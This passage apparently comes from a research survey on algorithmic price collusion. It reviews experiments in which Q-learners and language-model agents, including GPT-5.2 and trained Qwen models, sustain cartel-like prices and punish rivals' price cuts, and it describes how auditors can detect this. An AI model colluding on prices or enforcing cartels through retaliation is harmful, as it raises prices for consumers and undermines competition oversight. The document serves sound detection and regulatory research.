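Q-learners in the pricing game responded by 1.30 per unit, well above the baseline, and the deviation lost money. This confirms the original finding with a stricter comparison. In the trading market, by contrast, Q-learners did not respond to a deviation, even though they covered 86% of the distance from Nash to the cartel outcome with an ordinary amount of random trading. A trader that deviated gained about 23% of a period's Nash profit.

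Tran and Yu trace this restraint to a bias in learning. Random price movements sometimes make a large order look worse than it is, and the agent stops trying it before the estimate can be corrected. When they changed the algorithm to also update the values of orders it had not placed, the restraint disappeared. With very little random trading, the Q-learners did respond to the deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

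Prompted language models rarely punished. In 140 tests of traders without instructions to punish, only 2 responses were significantly above zero, and chance alone would produce about 3. Many of these traders earned less than the Nash profit, so they had no cartel to protect and no reason to punish. There were no significant responses in the 35 more relevant tests, where the traders earned at least the Nash profit.

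Of nine language models in the pricing game, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a best responder. This response could enforce a cartel, but GPT-5.2 reached stable, cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions. Of the other six, one settled well above the monopoly price and earned less than the Nash profit, one ended with very unequal prices, two settled at low prices, and two still had falling prices after 100 periods. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, which is not a significant difference with so few sessions.

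The researchers then rebuilt the two cartel-like sessions from their saved records and forced six more cuts in each. The rival matched them almost exactly, cutting by 0.99 and 1.01 for each unit of the forced cut. In one of these sessions, they then changed the sentence stating the model's objective so that only current profit counted, and left the history and notes unchanged. The response fell to 0.40, about what a best responder would do. This result rests on only four cuts, but it is good evidence that GPT-5.2 matched cuts because of the effect on future profits.

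Profit figures alone would not have distinguished the original sessions from the placebo, in which the rival was only best-responding. By cutting its price, the deviator lost 0.28 and 0.41 of a period's Nash profit in the two original sessions, and 0.29 in the placebo. The deviator's own later prices had also changed, which added to its loss. Tran and Yu therefore judge GPT-5.2 by the size of the rival's response.

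### How training produces deterred agents and enforcers

Tran and Yu's deterred agents and enforcers were the same model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained against different partners. Tran and Yu used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that plays several sessions in parallel and makes prices more likely if they earned more than the group average. Each price received credit for its immediate profit and, at a discount, for profits in later periods.

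One group of agents trained against a tit-for-tat script. An agent that undercuts the script wins extra customers once, and then the script matches the lower price. The agents learned to stay at the monopoly price. When the researchers gave them credit only for current profit, the agents undercut the script until prices reached the Nash level, so the prospect of retaliation had kept prices up. But the script never cuts first, so these agents had no chance in training to learn what to do when a rival undercuts them.

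Another group of agents trained against a scripted cheater, which charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10–25% about half the time. An agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the Nash price and the cheater's price. The war cost the agent 27% of a period's Nash profit but would have earned it about 5% more over a whole session than its best alternative.

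The agents learned to copy the cheater's last price, and none learned the price war. In about 40,000 responses to a price cut, each agent tried the price war between 5 and 23 times, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Copying was profitable because the cheater had often returned to the monopoly price by the next period, so the agent undercut it and took its customers. The agents learned this rule as a way to exploit a cheater, but it becomes tit-for-tat when two such agents meet.

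The table shows the results when each agent played a copy of itself. The cheater row is from the first of nine training runs, and the last column gives the gain over nine periods as a fraction of one period's Nash profit.

| Training partner | Price index | Profit relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
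| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Both pairs in the last two rows held their prices at twice their cost so steadily that even a regression on the rival's past price would have no variation to fit. In the first row, the cut lost money even though nobody responded, because prices were already near the Nash level, where a further cut lowers profit on its own. An unprofitable cut is therefore evidence of enforcement only if prices are high and the rival responds.

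The test can also show which of two firms is the enforcer. When the researchers put a tit-for-tat-trained agent in a market with a cheater-trained one, both again charged twice their cost. When the tit-for-tat-trained agent was made to cut its price, the cheater-trained agent matched the cut in full, and the tit-for-tat-trained agent lost 0.49 of a period's Nash profit. When the cheater-trained agent was made to do the same, the tit-for-tat-trained agent ignored the cut, and the cheater-trained agent gained 0.40 of a period's Nash profit.

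To check that the difference came from training and not from the prices the agents had reached, the researchers held prices at twice cost for eight periods in several kinds of agent pair, then forced a price cut. Cheater-trained agents matched the cut in full. Agents trained against the cheater with credit only for current profit lowered their prices by 0.11 for each unit of the forced cut, and tit-for-tat-trained agents did not follow it at all.

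Four of the nine cheater-trained runs produced enforcers, two of them only narrowly. In three more, the pair kept its prices high and matched the cut, but the cut was still profitable. In the other two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. Tran and Yu also trained larger Qwen3 models and a small Llama model against the same cheater, and three of nine pairs enforced high prices. Enforcement was a by-product of exploiting the cheater, and further training did not reinforce it. Another 50 rounds of training against copies of itself weakened one of the enforcers until a 10% cut was slightly profitable.

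### Choosing the deviation

The test result for a pair can depend on how large the forced cut is. In the first cheater-trained run, the researchers recalculated the gain using the training discount factor of 0.9. Cuts of 2% and 5% gained the deviating firm 0.07 and 0.11 of a period's Nash profit, although the rival matched them in full. A 10% cut lost it 0.06 and a 20% cut lost it 1.22, so these agents deterred only the larger cuts. Small cuts were profitable because the pair was charging slightly more than the monopoly price, and a small cut moved both firms towards a more profitable level. A pair of Llama agents ignored 2% cuts but answered larger ones with lasting price reductions.

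When prices are already near the Nash level, the most profitable deviation may be a price cut too small for a rival to notice, or for researchers to distinguish the rival's response from noise. Tran and Yu therefore also test a visible 10% cut, rather than using only the most profitable one.

The price and period at which a forced cut begins can also affect whether it sets off a price war. In one experiment, the researchers replaced one in ten of the agent's answers to the cheater with a price war during training, and credited the war to the agent as if it had chosen it. The agents in all four runs then learned to start wars themselves, but three of them did so only in situations like those in which they had learned it. In one run, a 20% cut from the monopoly price set off a war that lost the deviator about four periods' worth of Nash profit. The deviator lost only about 0.7 periods' worth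 when it made the same cut from twice cost, the price where the pair normally settled. In another run, a cut from twice cost set off a war early in the session but not 50 periods in.

Changing the prompt can also change the policy under test. Tran and Yu added a line to the prompt giving a "reference price" of 1.34, and 12 of the 19 trained agents they tested adopted that price in at least 90% of periods. An audit should therefore use the prompt the agent actually runs with.

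A one-period price cut, like a partner that defects only once, misses strategies that punish only persistent deviations. Calvano and colleagues also forced five-period cuts and saw a similar pattern of punishment and recovery, so their Q-learners probably don't use such strategies. Language models still might, because Tran and Yu's main tests used one-period deviations.

The length of the recording can reverse the result. Suppose two agents copy each other's last price, and one cuts its price by 10% from twice cost. They will then take turns being the cheaper firm. In units of one period's Nash profit, the deviator gains 0.395 in the first period, loses 0.434 in the second, and keeps alternating between the two. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cut loses 0.18 in total if this continues forever. Over nine periods, which begin and end with a gain, it appears to gain 0.20, but adding a tenth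 period would turn that into a loss of 0.07. In three of the nine cheater-trained runs, the copies did take turns being cheaper, so the count of four enforcing runs probably depends partly on the nine-period window.

### How much data the test needs

A finding of no response is stronger evidence when the test was likely to detect one. When traders could see each other's orders, the typical test had an 80% chance of detecting a response of 0.06. Traders told to punish responded by 0.34, so the test would very probably have found punishment of that strength. When traders saw only the total order flow, even those told to punish responded by 0.06, about the smallest response the typical test could detect. The null results from those markets are therefore weak evidence about whether the agents would punish.

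Repeated cuts in the same session share a history, so they are not fully independent evidence. GPT-5.2's response of 1.01 came from 24 cuts in 8 sessions. If each session counts as one observation, the lower end of the 95% interval for the 10% cut is 0.77, still well above the baseline. For the most profitable cut, the interval widens enough to include an ordinary best response.

Trained agents raise a different problem because they choose nearly the same price every time. A hundred price cuts against one agent give an extremely narrow interval, but that interval describes a single training run. The sample size for estimating how often the training method produces enforcers is the number of runs. With enforcement in four of nine runs, the 95% interval for the true share is 14% to 79%.

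If a model interface can give different answers to the same input, each comparison is less informative, because the two copies may diverge before the deviation has any effect. Averaging over many pairs still gives a usable estimate, and an A/A test, in which neither copy is forced to deviate, shows how much difference to expect from noise alone. If seeds make the answers reproducible, the deviation tests need about as many model calls as the original run.

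### Systems that cannot be copied

A deployed language-model agent may be easier to reconstruct than other pricing software because much of its state is text. Tran and Yu rebuilt their GPT-5.2 sessions from the saved prices, sales results and the agents' notes to themselves. An authority with the same records, the exact model and the prompt could rebuild one firm's agent. To run it, the authority would still have to supply the rival and the customers, and it would have to estimate real-market demand, which followed a known formula in the experiment.

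A simulated replica of the market has the same weakness. Agents can punish in one situation and not in another, so the replica has to reproduce the prices the real firms settled on and the history behind them, as well as the market's rules.

Forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing them with matched markets takes many more observations, because local changes in demand or cost affect the comparison. If the agents are still learning, they also learn from the forced cut. A deterred agent that sees a rival leave the cut unpunished may learn that undercutting is safe, which would change the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

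## Whether the response to a deviation really deters

When Calvano and colleagues forced a Q-learning agent to cut its price, its rival cut too, the deviator lost money, and both prices recovered within a few periods. They took this as evidence of punishment. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price rises also set off price wars. They added that the algorithms could settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and penalise deviations from those too.

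Punishing a price rise looks pointless. Suppose both firms charge 1.78 and one raises its price to the monopoly level. Under the standard demand formula, its profit for that period falls from 0.32 to 0.26, while its rival's rises to nearly 0.40. The rival therefore has no reason to deter the move.

Even so, agents that respond to price rises may still be using a punishment strategy. In Friedman's construction, any departure from the agreed prices, up or down, ends cooperation. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium strategy can punish price rises. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* that grim trigger also punishes higher prices, but they find it puzzling that agents learning purely by trial and error would learn to do this.

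The price drop after a deviation may come partly from how the agents are initialised. Before training, a Q-learner's table values each price by what it would earn against a rival that prices at random. The best price against such a rival is 1.58, according to *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), so every agent starts out preferring 1.58 in every situation. If an agent later learns to charge 1.78 on the usual path but learns little about other situations, its price will fall after any disturbance, whether upward or downward. This can't explain the whole response, because rivals that had been charging 1.78 dropped to about 1.54, below 1.58, after a forced cut.

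### Why prices return

With learning switched off, each agent's next price depends only on the last pair of prices, so a given pair always leads to the same next pair. The standard game has only 225 pairs, so play must eventually return to one it has already visited and repeat from there. The pair or cycle that repeats is called an attractor, and the starting pairs that lead to it are its basin.

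A game with two prices, the monopoly price (high) and the Nash price (low), has only four price pairs, so the whole map fits in a small table. The first column of results below uses an example from den Boer and colleagues. Firm 1 charges the high price unless it alone charged the low price last time. Firm 2 charges the high price unless it alone charged the high price last time. In the second column, both firms play win-stay lose-shift, which here means charging the high price if the two prices matched last time and the low price otherwise.

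| Last prices (firm 1, firm 2) | Next prices, example pair | Next prices, win-stay lose-shift pair |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | high, high | high, high |
| low, high | low, low | low, low |
| high, low | high, high | low, low |
| low, low | high, high | high, high |

In both columns, each pair's only attractor is high prices, which it reaches from every starting point within two periods. If an investigator forces firm 1 to cut its price, the two records are identical. Firm 2 follows with a low price, then both firms return to the high price. Firm 1 loses money from the cut if the discount factor is above about 0.27.

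In the example pair, firm 1 never reacts to a price cut by firm 2, so firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.37 a period instead of 0.34. In the win-stay lose-shift pair, each firm responds to the other's price cuts, and neither can gain by deviating.

Den Boer and colleagues use their example to show that a price drop, a recovery and an unprofitable cut can all occur without an equilibrium. The example weakens the forced-cut test less than it seems to, because forcing firm 2 to cut as well would immediately expose the problem. But in the two columns, prices return in the same way whether or not both firms are deterred, so the recovery is not evidence of deterrence.

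### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the standard pricing game, froze them and worked out the complete map for each pair. They first repeated the original test, in which one agent is forced to cut its price for one period. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both agents returned to their old price or cycle in 1,006. This settles one of den Boer and colleagues' objections, that the averages Calvano and colleagues reported might hide many pairs that behaved quite differently.

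In 914 pairs (89%), all 225 states led to a single attractor. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues found something similar in 92% of their sessions and concluded that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival's price fell to about 1.51 and then recovered, which confirms what Epivent and Lambin observed.

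To find out how much of this comes from training, the researchers built another 1,024 pairs with random numbers in their tables. These pairs had 3.4 attractors on average, and the largest basin typically covered 77.5% of the states. The random pairs still returned to their exact earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. The trained pairs returned faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14, and more often to prices well above Nash.

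So a return to earlier prices is common even without any learning, although training makes it faster and more reliable. But this comparison covers only the return. A single attractor determines where play ends up, not the path it takes, and a deviation is costly because of the low prices along that path. The win-stay lose-shift pair also has a single attractor, and it does deter deviations.

Another part of the audit compared each agent's reaction to its rival's price with the price that would maximise the agent's current profit. The two were only loosely related, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as evidence against a learned threat, but it is weak evidence because a punishment need not resemble a best response or be proportional to the deviation.

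The researchers also wrote two punishment strategies by hand to check whether a table of this size could hold one. One charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and otherwise cooperates. The other is grim trigger. Both worked as intended against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods. The learned tables could therefore have contained a clear punishment rule, but their entries away from the usual prices showed no visible pattern.

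Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace this disorder to the way exploration fades during training. The agents increasingly visit only a few price pairs near the ones they settle on, so the entries for other pairs are based on a handful of samples or on their starting values. If they are right, spreading the same amount of training over more price pairs should weaken coordination, and the average price index did fall from 0.64 with 15 available prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100.

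### Unfamiliar rivals

An agent that understood punishment would probably cooperate with a rival that punishes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by playing each trained agent against grim trigger. They started every game at the cooperative price, because grim trigger would treat most random starting prices as a defection and charge the Nash price from the beginning. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut grim trigger within four periods, which set off permanent punishment, and those agents never cooperated again.

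The agents were clearly not responding to this opponent's threat. But they were frozen, so they could not learn from the punishment, and they had trained against only one partner, which behaved differently. An agent that had learned not to undercut its training partner might still undercut a grim-trigger opponent. The result is even weaker evidence about whether the agents would punish others.

The agents' price index averaged 0.155 against nine scripted opponents, compared with 0.67 against their own partners. It ranged from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. No scripted opponent, whether punishing or cooperative, restored the high prices.

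Re-matching is a fairer version of this test because the new partner was trained in the same way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took agents from different runs, paired them at random with learning off and averaged the long-run prices over all 225 starting points. Across 2,000 such pairings, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4% of pairings. The index was about as low, at 0.138, when the agents' original pairs had settled at the same price. The drop therefore happened because the new partners had no shared way to return to a high price, not because they disagreed about how high it should be.

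Calvano and colleagues had also re-matched their agents, but let them keep learning. The profit index fell from 85% to about 20% before further learning partly restored it. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) re-matched frozen agents that could choose among 20 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that these agents' prices fell to the Nash level on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning each agent had adapted too closely to its training partner.

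They also found that high prices did survive re-matching when each agent could see only its own last price. Such an agent cannot detect a rival's price cut, so it cannot react to one. The high prices that carried over to new partners therefore could not have depended on punishment.

Re-matching shows that the agents had not learned a general rule for keeping prices high, but the original partners may still have been deterring each other. If each agent punishes departures from a routine it shares only with its original partner, re-matched agents will treat each other's normal prices as departures, and the resulting price war may never end. The result is more useful for choosing remedies, because a regulator that broke up the pairings could bring prices down, though only for a while if the agents keep learning. In the original experiment, re-matched agents needed tens of thousands of periods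 to coordinate again.

### The best possible deviation

A more direct test of deterrence is to calculate the most a firm could gain if it knew exactly how its partner would respond. Write s for the last pair of prices, r(s) for the price the frozen partner charges next, and π(p, r) for the firm's profit when it charges p and its partner charges r. The most the firm can earn from s onwards is

V(s) = max over p of [π(p, r(s)) + δ × V(p, r(s))].

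The first term is this period's profit. The second is the discounted value of the new price pair, which the firm's own choice helps determine. V has one unknown value for each of the 225 states. Dynamic programming finds these values by starting with a guess and applying the formula to every state repeatedly until they stop changing. The firm's best plan is to charge the price that attains the maximum in each state. The gain from this plan is V at the prices where the pair settled, minus what the firm earns by staying there.

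This calculation also meets den Boer and colleagues' requirement for establishing punishment. They argue that permanent price rises and cuts need testing as well as one-period cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise their position as saying that a systematic test would have to check every unilateral deviation. Den Boer and colleagues could list all 256 pairs of strategies with two prices, but with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits. Fixing one partner's policy makes such a list unnecessary. That policy depends only on the previous period, so the 225 values cover every plan the firm could follow, however long or complicated.

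Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the deviator gained 0.035 in the first period and then lost 0.208, for a net loss of about half a period's profit. But the best plan raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, with a median of 16.2%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents had no better plan, and this was true of both agents in only one pair.

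A made-up variation on the earlier example shows how both results can hold. Two firms charge 1.78, one cuts to 1.58, and its rival answers with 1.54. In the forced-deviation test, the deviator then returns to its learned policy and loses money. But the rival's table also contains two odd entries. After charging 1.54 against a price of 1.51, the rival raises its price to 1.93, and it stays there for as long as the other firm charges 1.74.

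A firm that knew this would charge 1.51 in the second period and 1.74 from then on. It would earn 0.25 in the second period but about 0.41 in every later one, compared with 0.32 before the deviation. With a discount factor of 0.95, the whole plan gains about 23%. The rival punished the price cut, but the punishment led to a state in which the deviator could exploit the rival.

For comparison with the 17.5%, the demand formula implies that a firm could raise its profit by about 10% by undercutting a rival that kept its price at 1.78 forever, whatever the firm did. The comparison is rough because the trained pairs settled at different prices, but it suggests that the learned responses gave no protection against a fully informed deviator and may even have created extra opportunities for it.

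Some of the gap may come from incomplete training. The main experiment ran for a fixed two million steps with regular restarts, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained their agents until the policies stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs using that stopping rule. A one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4% on average, about as much as against a rival that never reacted. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

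### The case for genuine punishment

Calvano and colleagues (2023) defend the forced-cut test by showing that it can distinguish genuine collusion, which is sustained by punishment, from spurious collusion, which results from a failure to learn. They compared Q-learners that explored at random with others that started with unrealistically high estimates of every price's value, a known source of learning failures.

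The random explorers reached high prices only when they were patient and could remember the last period; otherwise they priced close to cost. The other group settled on high prices even without memory or patience. The patient random explorers punished forced price cuts, but the agents that had reached high prices without memory or patience did not. This is good evidence that the future consequences of undercutting affected what the random explorers learned, even if their final policies had gaps.

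An equilibrium check in the 2020 experiment seems to contradict the audit. Calvano and colleagues compared each agent's policy with the best reply to its partner at the prices where the pair had settled. In about half of the sessions, both agents were playing the best reply, and the average loss from not playing it was only 0.2%. Yet Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found just one pair in 1,024 in which neither agent could do better.

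Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two checks measure different things. In their reading, the earlier procedure by Calvano and colleagues evaluates changing one price and then following the agent's own learned policy, and only in states the pair visits. They are probably right, because Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which is how one values a fixed policy. The equations for a best reply are not linear, because they contain a maximum in every state.

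A policy is optimal if no single change improves it in any state, including states the agents never visit. In the made-up case above, there may be no profitable single change at 1.78, because the profitable second step happens at prices the pair never visits. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their agents rarely played best replies in all states, visited or not.

More advanced learning algorithms may punish more consistently. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied agents that use one neural network to choose a price and another to estimate how valuable each price is. These agents can set any price within a range and do not need a separate table entry for each situation. After 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learners, 36% of forced one-period price cuts were unprofitable. In these cases, the agents typically matched each other's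 low price and then raised prices together in small steps.

Frick reports this pattern in all retained runs, but he retained only runs in which the cut lost money. The pattern therefore shows how successful punishment works but doesn't measure how often it occurs. In about 20% of the simulations where the cut was profitable, the response was similar but too weak to deter. The share of unprofitable cuts was also higher, at 41%, after just 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to Nash and a punishment had little to protect.

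Two further checks are more persuasive. When Frick repeated the cut for five periods, 83% of the cuts that had been unprofitable stayed unprofitable, and the exceptions gained only hundredths of a percent. He also mapped the learned policies. In one representative run, the map had two attractors, one near the Nash price and one at a high price. The pair returned to the high price after a small deviation but ended up near Nash after a large one. The outcome in that run therefore depended on the size of the deviation, unlike in the Q-learning pairs with a single attractor.

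These results do not contradict the audit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims to table-based Q-learners and leave open whether neural networks learn to punish. Frick tested cuts of different sizes and durations but did not compute the best possible plan, so his agents may also be vulnerable to a more elaborate deviation.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Q-learners that settle on collusive prices implicitly follow a version of Abreu's simple profile. It supports this with earlier research in which agents retaliated after deviations. This evidence is insufficient because Abreu's theory also requires that punishing be the punisher's best choice, a condition Q-learners rarely meet in states they don't usually visit. The paper's proposed safeguard would prevent learners from settling on equilibria sustained by threats,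 so it may not help where prices stay high for another reason.

### Different standards of deterrence

Much of the disagreement is about which deviations must be unprofitable. The table lists the main standards and how Q-learners in the standard pricing game perform on each.

| Used by | What must not pay | How often Q-learners meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | A one-period cut followed by a return to the learned policy | More than 95% of cases; 92% of pairs in the replication |
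| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Any plan of any length, starting from the usual prices | Both agents in 1 of 1,024 pairs |
| Abreu's theory | Any plan, starting from any pair of prices | Very rarely |

The number of available prices also matters. Den Boer and colleagues could identify every equilibrium in their two-price game, and about 43% of 1,000 simulated pairs reached one with a reward-punishment strategy. Nearly all of these pairs played win-stay lose-shift. Both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices occurred without such an equilibrium. Still, 43% is far more than one pair in 1,024, probably because two prices give a deviator far fewer elaborate plans to choose from.

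Den Boer and colleagues also ask the broader question of whether a firm would want to use the algorithm at all. They paired Q-learning with Exp3, a simple algorithm that gradually shifts towards prices that have earned more. They measured discounted profit from the start of learning, on a scale where 0 is the Nash level and 1 the monopoly level. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners earned 0.49 each. When one firm switched to Exp3, that firm earned 0.62 and its rival earned 0.26. With a discount factor of 0.95, the switch made almost no difference, because profits after the first 165 periods hardly count and both algorithms are still learning at that point.

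The later version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026) concludes that Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. This is a good reason to doubt that firms would choose Q-learning, but it does not establish whether two agents that are already trained deter each other.

The appropriate standard depends on whose behaviour an investigator wants to explain. A Q-learner explores by trying one random price and then usually returning to its policy, especially late in training. It therefore has most experience of one-period deviations, and their consequences can help explain why it learned not to undercut. The agents tried simple price cuts during training but not the elaborate plans that would have been profitable, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's conclusion that prices stay high because deviation is never tried holds only for those plans. A competitor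 with its own analysts could study the agent's responses and plan several steps ahead, so the best-response calculation better indicates whether that competitor would be deterred.

An investigator should force price cuts on each firm in turn and measure the cost of the low-price phase instead of relying on the later recovery in prices. If both policies are available as tables, the investigator can also calculate the best response to each and compare the gain with the gain available against a rival that never reacts. Neural networks and language models have too many possible states for an exact calculation, so the investigator could instead train a new agent against the frozen one. Any profit the new agent gains by deviating would be a lower bound on what the best plan could achieve, but failing to find a profitable plan would not prove that none exists.

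## Removing memory, foresight or the power to punish

If two agents keep prices high only because each would punish the other for undercutting, prices should fall once punishment becomes impossible. An ablation tests this by removing something the threat depends on and checking whether prices stay high. The deterrence condition, g ≤ ℓ × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ), shows what to remove. An agent that ignores the future has δ = 0, so the right-hand side is zero and no threat can deter a profitable cut. The same is true if the rival cannot remember the cut or cannot respond to it, because then ℓ = 0.

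If prices stay high after agents lose memory, foresight or the power to punish, something other than the threat of punishment must be keeping them high. A fall in prices is harder to interpret, because the removal may have changed more than the threat.

### Patient and myopic agents

Researchers can change a language-model agent's foresight by editing the objective in its prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models played the standard pricing game with a stated discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (myopic). The agents saw up to 100 periods of past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The researchers ran each pairing ten times with a DeepSeek reasoning model and five times with GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices and their distance from the Nash price.

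| Pair | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |

The DeepSeek pairs with matching objectives behaved as deterrence predicts. The mixed pair fit the prediction less closely. Threats cannot restrain an agent that ignores the future, so prices should have fallen to Nash, but they stayed 10% above it. In one typical run, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. The demand formula puts the myopic agent's most profitable price at about 1.55. Charging 1.60 reduced its profit by only about 1%, so it may not have found the better price.

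The GPT-5-mini results show that a prompt can change more than an agent's foresight. A firm that maximised current profit would charge 1.47, but the myopic pair priced barely above cost and earned about a tenth of the Nash profit. The patient pair priced so far above the monopoly level that it earned only about 7% more than the Nash profit. When the researchers told patient agents to avoid collusion, their price fell to 1.04, almost the same as the myopic pair's, although their discount factor was still 0.95.

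Keppo and colleagues show that the stated horizon affects prices, but they say that their experiments do not identify how the models collude. The effect is consistent with deterrence, but also with a model that associates long-term objectives with high prices and short-term ones with undercutting. Tran and Yu's myopic placebo is more informative because they measured both the price GPT-5.2 charged and how it responded to a price cut.

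### Agents that cannot see their rival

In 2018, the legal economist Joseph Harrington suggested that, in a market as simple as the standard pricing game, the law could stop algorithms from punishing rivals by prohibiting those that base their prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, tested whether this would prevent high prices. He trained Q-learners that saw only their own last price, in a version of the game with five available prices and products that were closer substitutes than in the standard game. Across 100 simulations, prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level.

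Courthoud then forced one agent to cut its price. The rival could not see the cut and kept its own price unchanged. But the deviating agent had learned to punish itself, and it lowered its price even further in the next period before returning to the usual level, losing money during this time.

An example with made-up prices and the standard demand formula shows how an agent's own pricing table can make undercutting look unprofitable. Two agents each charge 1.78 and earn 0.32. One cuts its price to 1.58 and earns 0.35, 0.03 more than before. Its table lists 1.30 as the price to charge after 1.58, so it charges 1.30 next and earns only 0.25, 0.07 less than before the cut. The agent therefore learns that cutting to 1.58 is a bad idea, although it could have earned 0.35 in every period by staying at 1.58.

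To discover this, the agent would have to experiment twice in a row, first with the cut and then with a different price. This almost never happens late in training. If the agent experiments once in a thousand periods, it experiments twice in a row about once in a million.

Courthoud points out that his blind agents meet Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires a reward-punishment scheme. However, neither agent enforces anything against the other, and a rival could permanently undercut one of them without provoking a response. Inspecting an algorithm's inputs can therefore rule out retaliation against a rival, but not high prices.

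Courthoud also proposed a retraining test, in which he froze one agent and let the other learn again from the beginning. The retrained agent found a more profitable strategy whether or not the original pair could see each other's prices, but it found nothing better against a rival that always charged the Nash price. The test can therefore detect prices that a rival could exploit, but it does not distinguish pairs that can retaliate from pairs that cannot.

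Removing information about a rival is also difficult. Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient DeepSeek agents, and the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. But this agent still saw its own sales, which give a strong hint when the rival cuts its price. A firm that stays at 1.80 loses about 30% of its sales if its rival drops from 1.80 to 1.62.

In theory, even a small chance of detection can deter a price cut. In their model, a firm detects a cut with probability ρ and then punishes permanently, so deterrence requires δ ≥ g/(g + ρℓ). For the earlier example of a cut from the monopoly price, g is 0.074 and ℓ is 0.115. With a discount factor of 0.95, a detection probability of about 3.4% would deter the cut.

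A market price can carry similar traces of what others did. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), traders that saw only the current price did not reach stable supra-competitive outcomes, even after the researchers strengthened the price signal in the network. Different sequences of orders can produce the same price, so traders may not be able to tell from the current price who caused it. The researchers therefore next tested adding price history.

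### High prices from the learning rule

Agents with neither memory nor foresight can still cooperate because of how they learn. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners that keep just two numbers, the estimated values of cooperating and defecting. In one version of their game, both players earn 3.6 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3.8 and the other earns 1.8.

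Suppose that the agents ignore the future. After each round, an agent moves its estimate for the action it took 5% of the way towards the payoff it received. Play can then go through a cycle:

1. While both agents cooperate, their estimates for cooperation stay near 3.6. Occasional experiments with defection earn 3.8, which gradually raises the estimate for defection above 3.6.
2. One agent starts defecting. Its partner now earns 1.8 from cooperating, so the partner's estimate for cooperation drops to about 3.5, and it soon defects too.
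3. Both agents now earn 2, and their estimates for defection fall quickly because they defect in almost every round. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change because they rarely cooperate.
4. Within a few rounds, cooperation has the higher estimate again, and both agents return to it.

Each agent is in effect comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the agents experiment independently but their estimates become correlated. With these payoffs, and with agents choosing one move in ten at random, their formula implies that the agents prefer cooperation about 99% of the time. If the agents start with the same estimates, the cycle can persist until about two thirds of moves are random. That threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor, so removing foresight would leave this kind of cooperation intact.

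A log of the cycle would look like punishment, since one agent defects, the other follows, and both then return to cooperation. Forcing a defection while the agents are still learning could start the same sequence. Freezing the agents first avoids this confusion, because an agent with no memory and no learning cannot respond to the forced defection.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found that prices can stay high even when agents have no memory and care only about current profit. In their market, the cheaper of two firms sells one unit at any price up to 10, and firms that charge the same price split the sale. The unit costs 2 to make, so the Nash price is just above 2 and the monopoly price is 10. The agents' initial profit estimates for each price were higher than any possible profit, which led them to try many prices, and they updated only the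 estimate for the price they had just charged. The median final price over 100 runs was 8.34.

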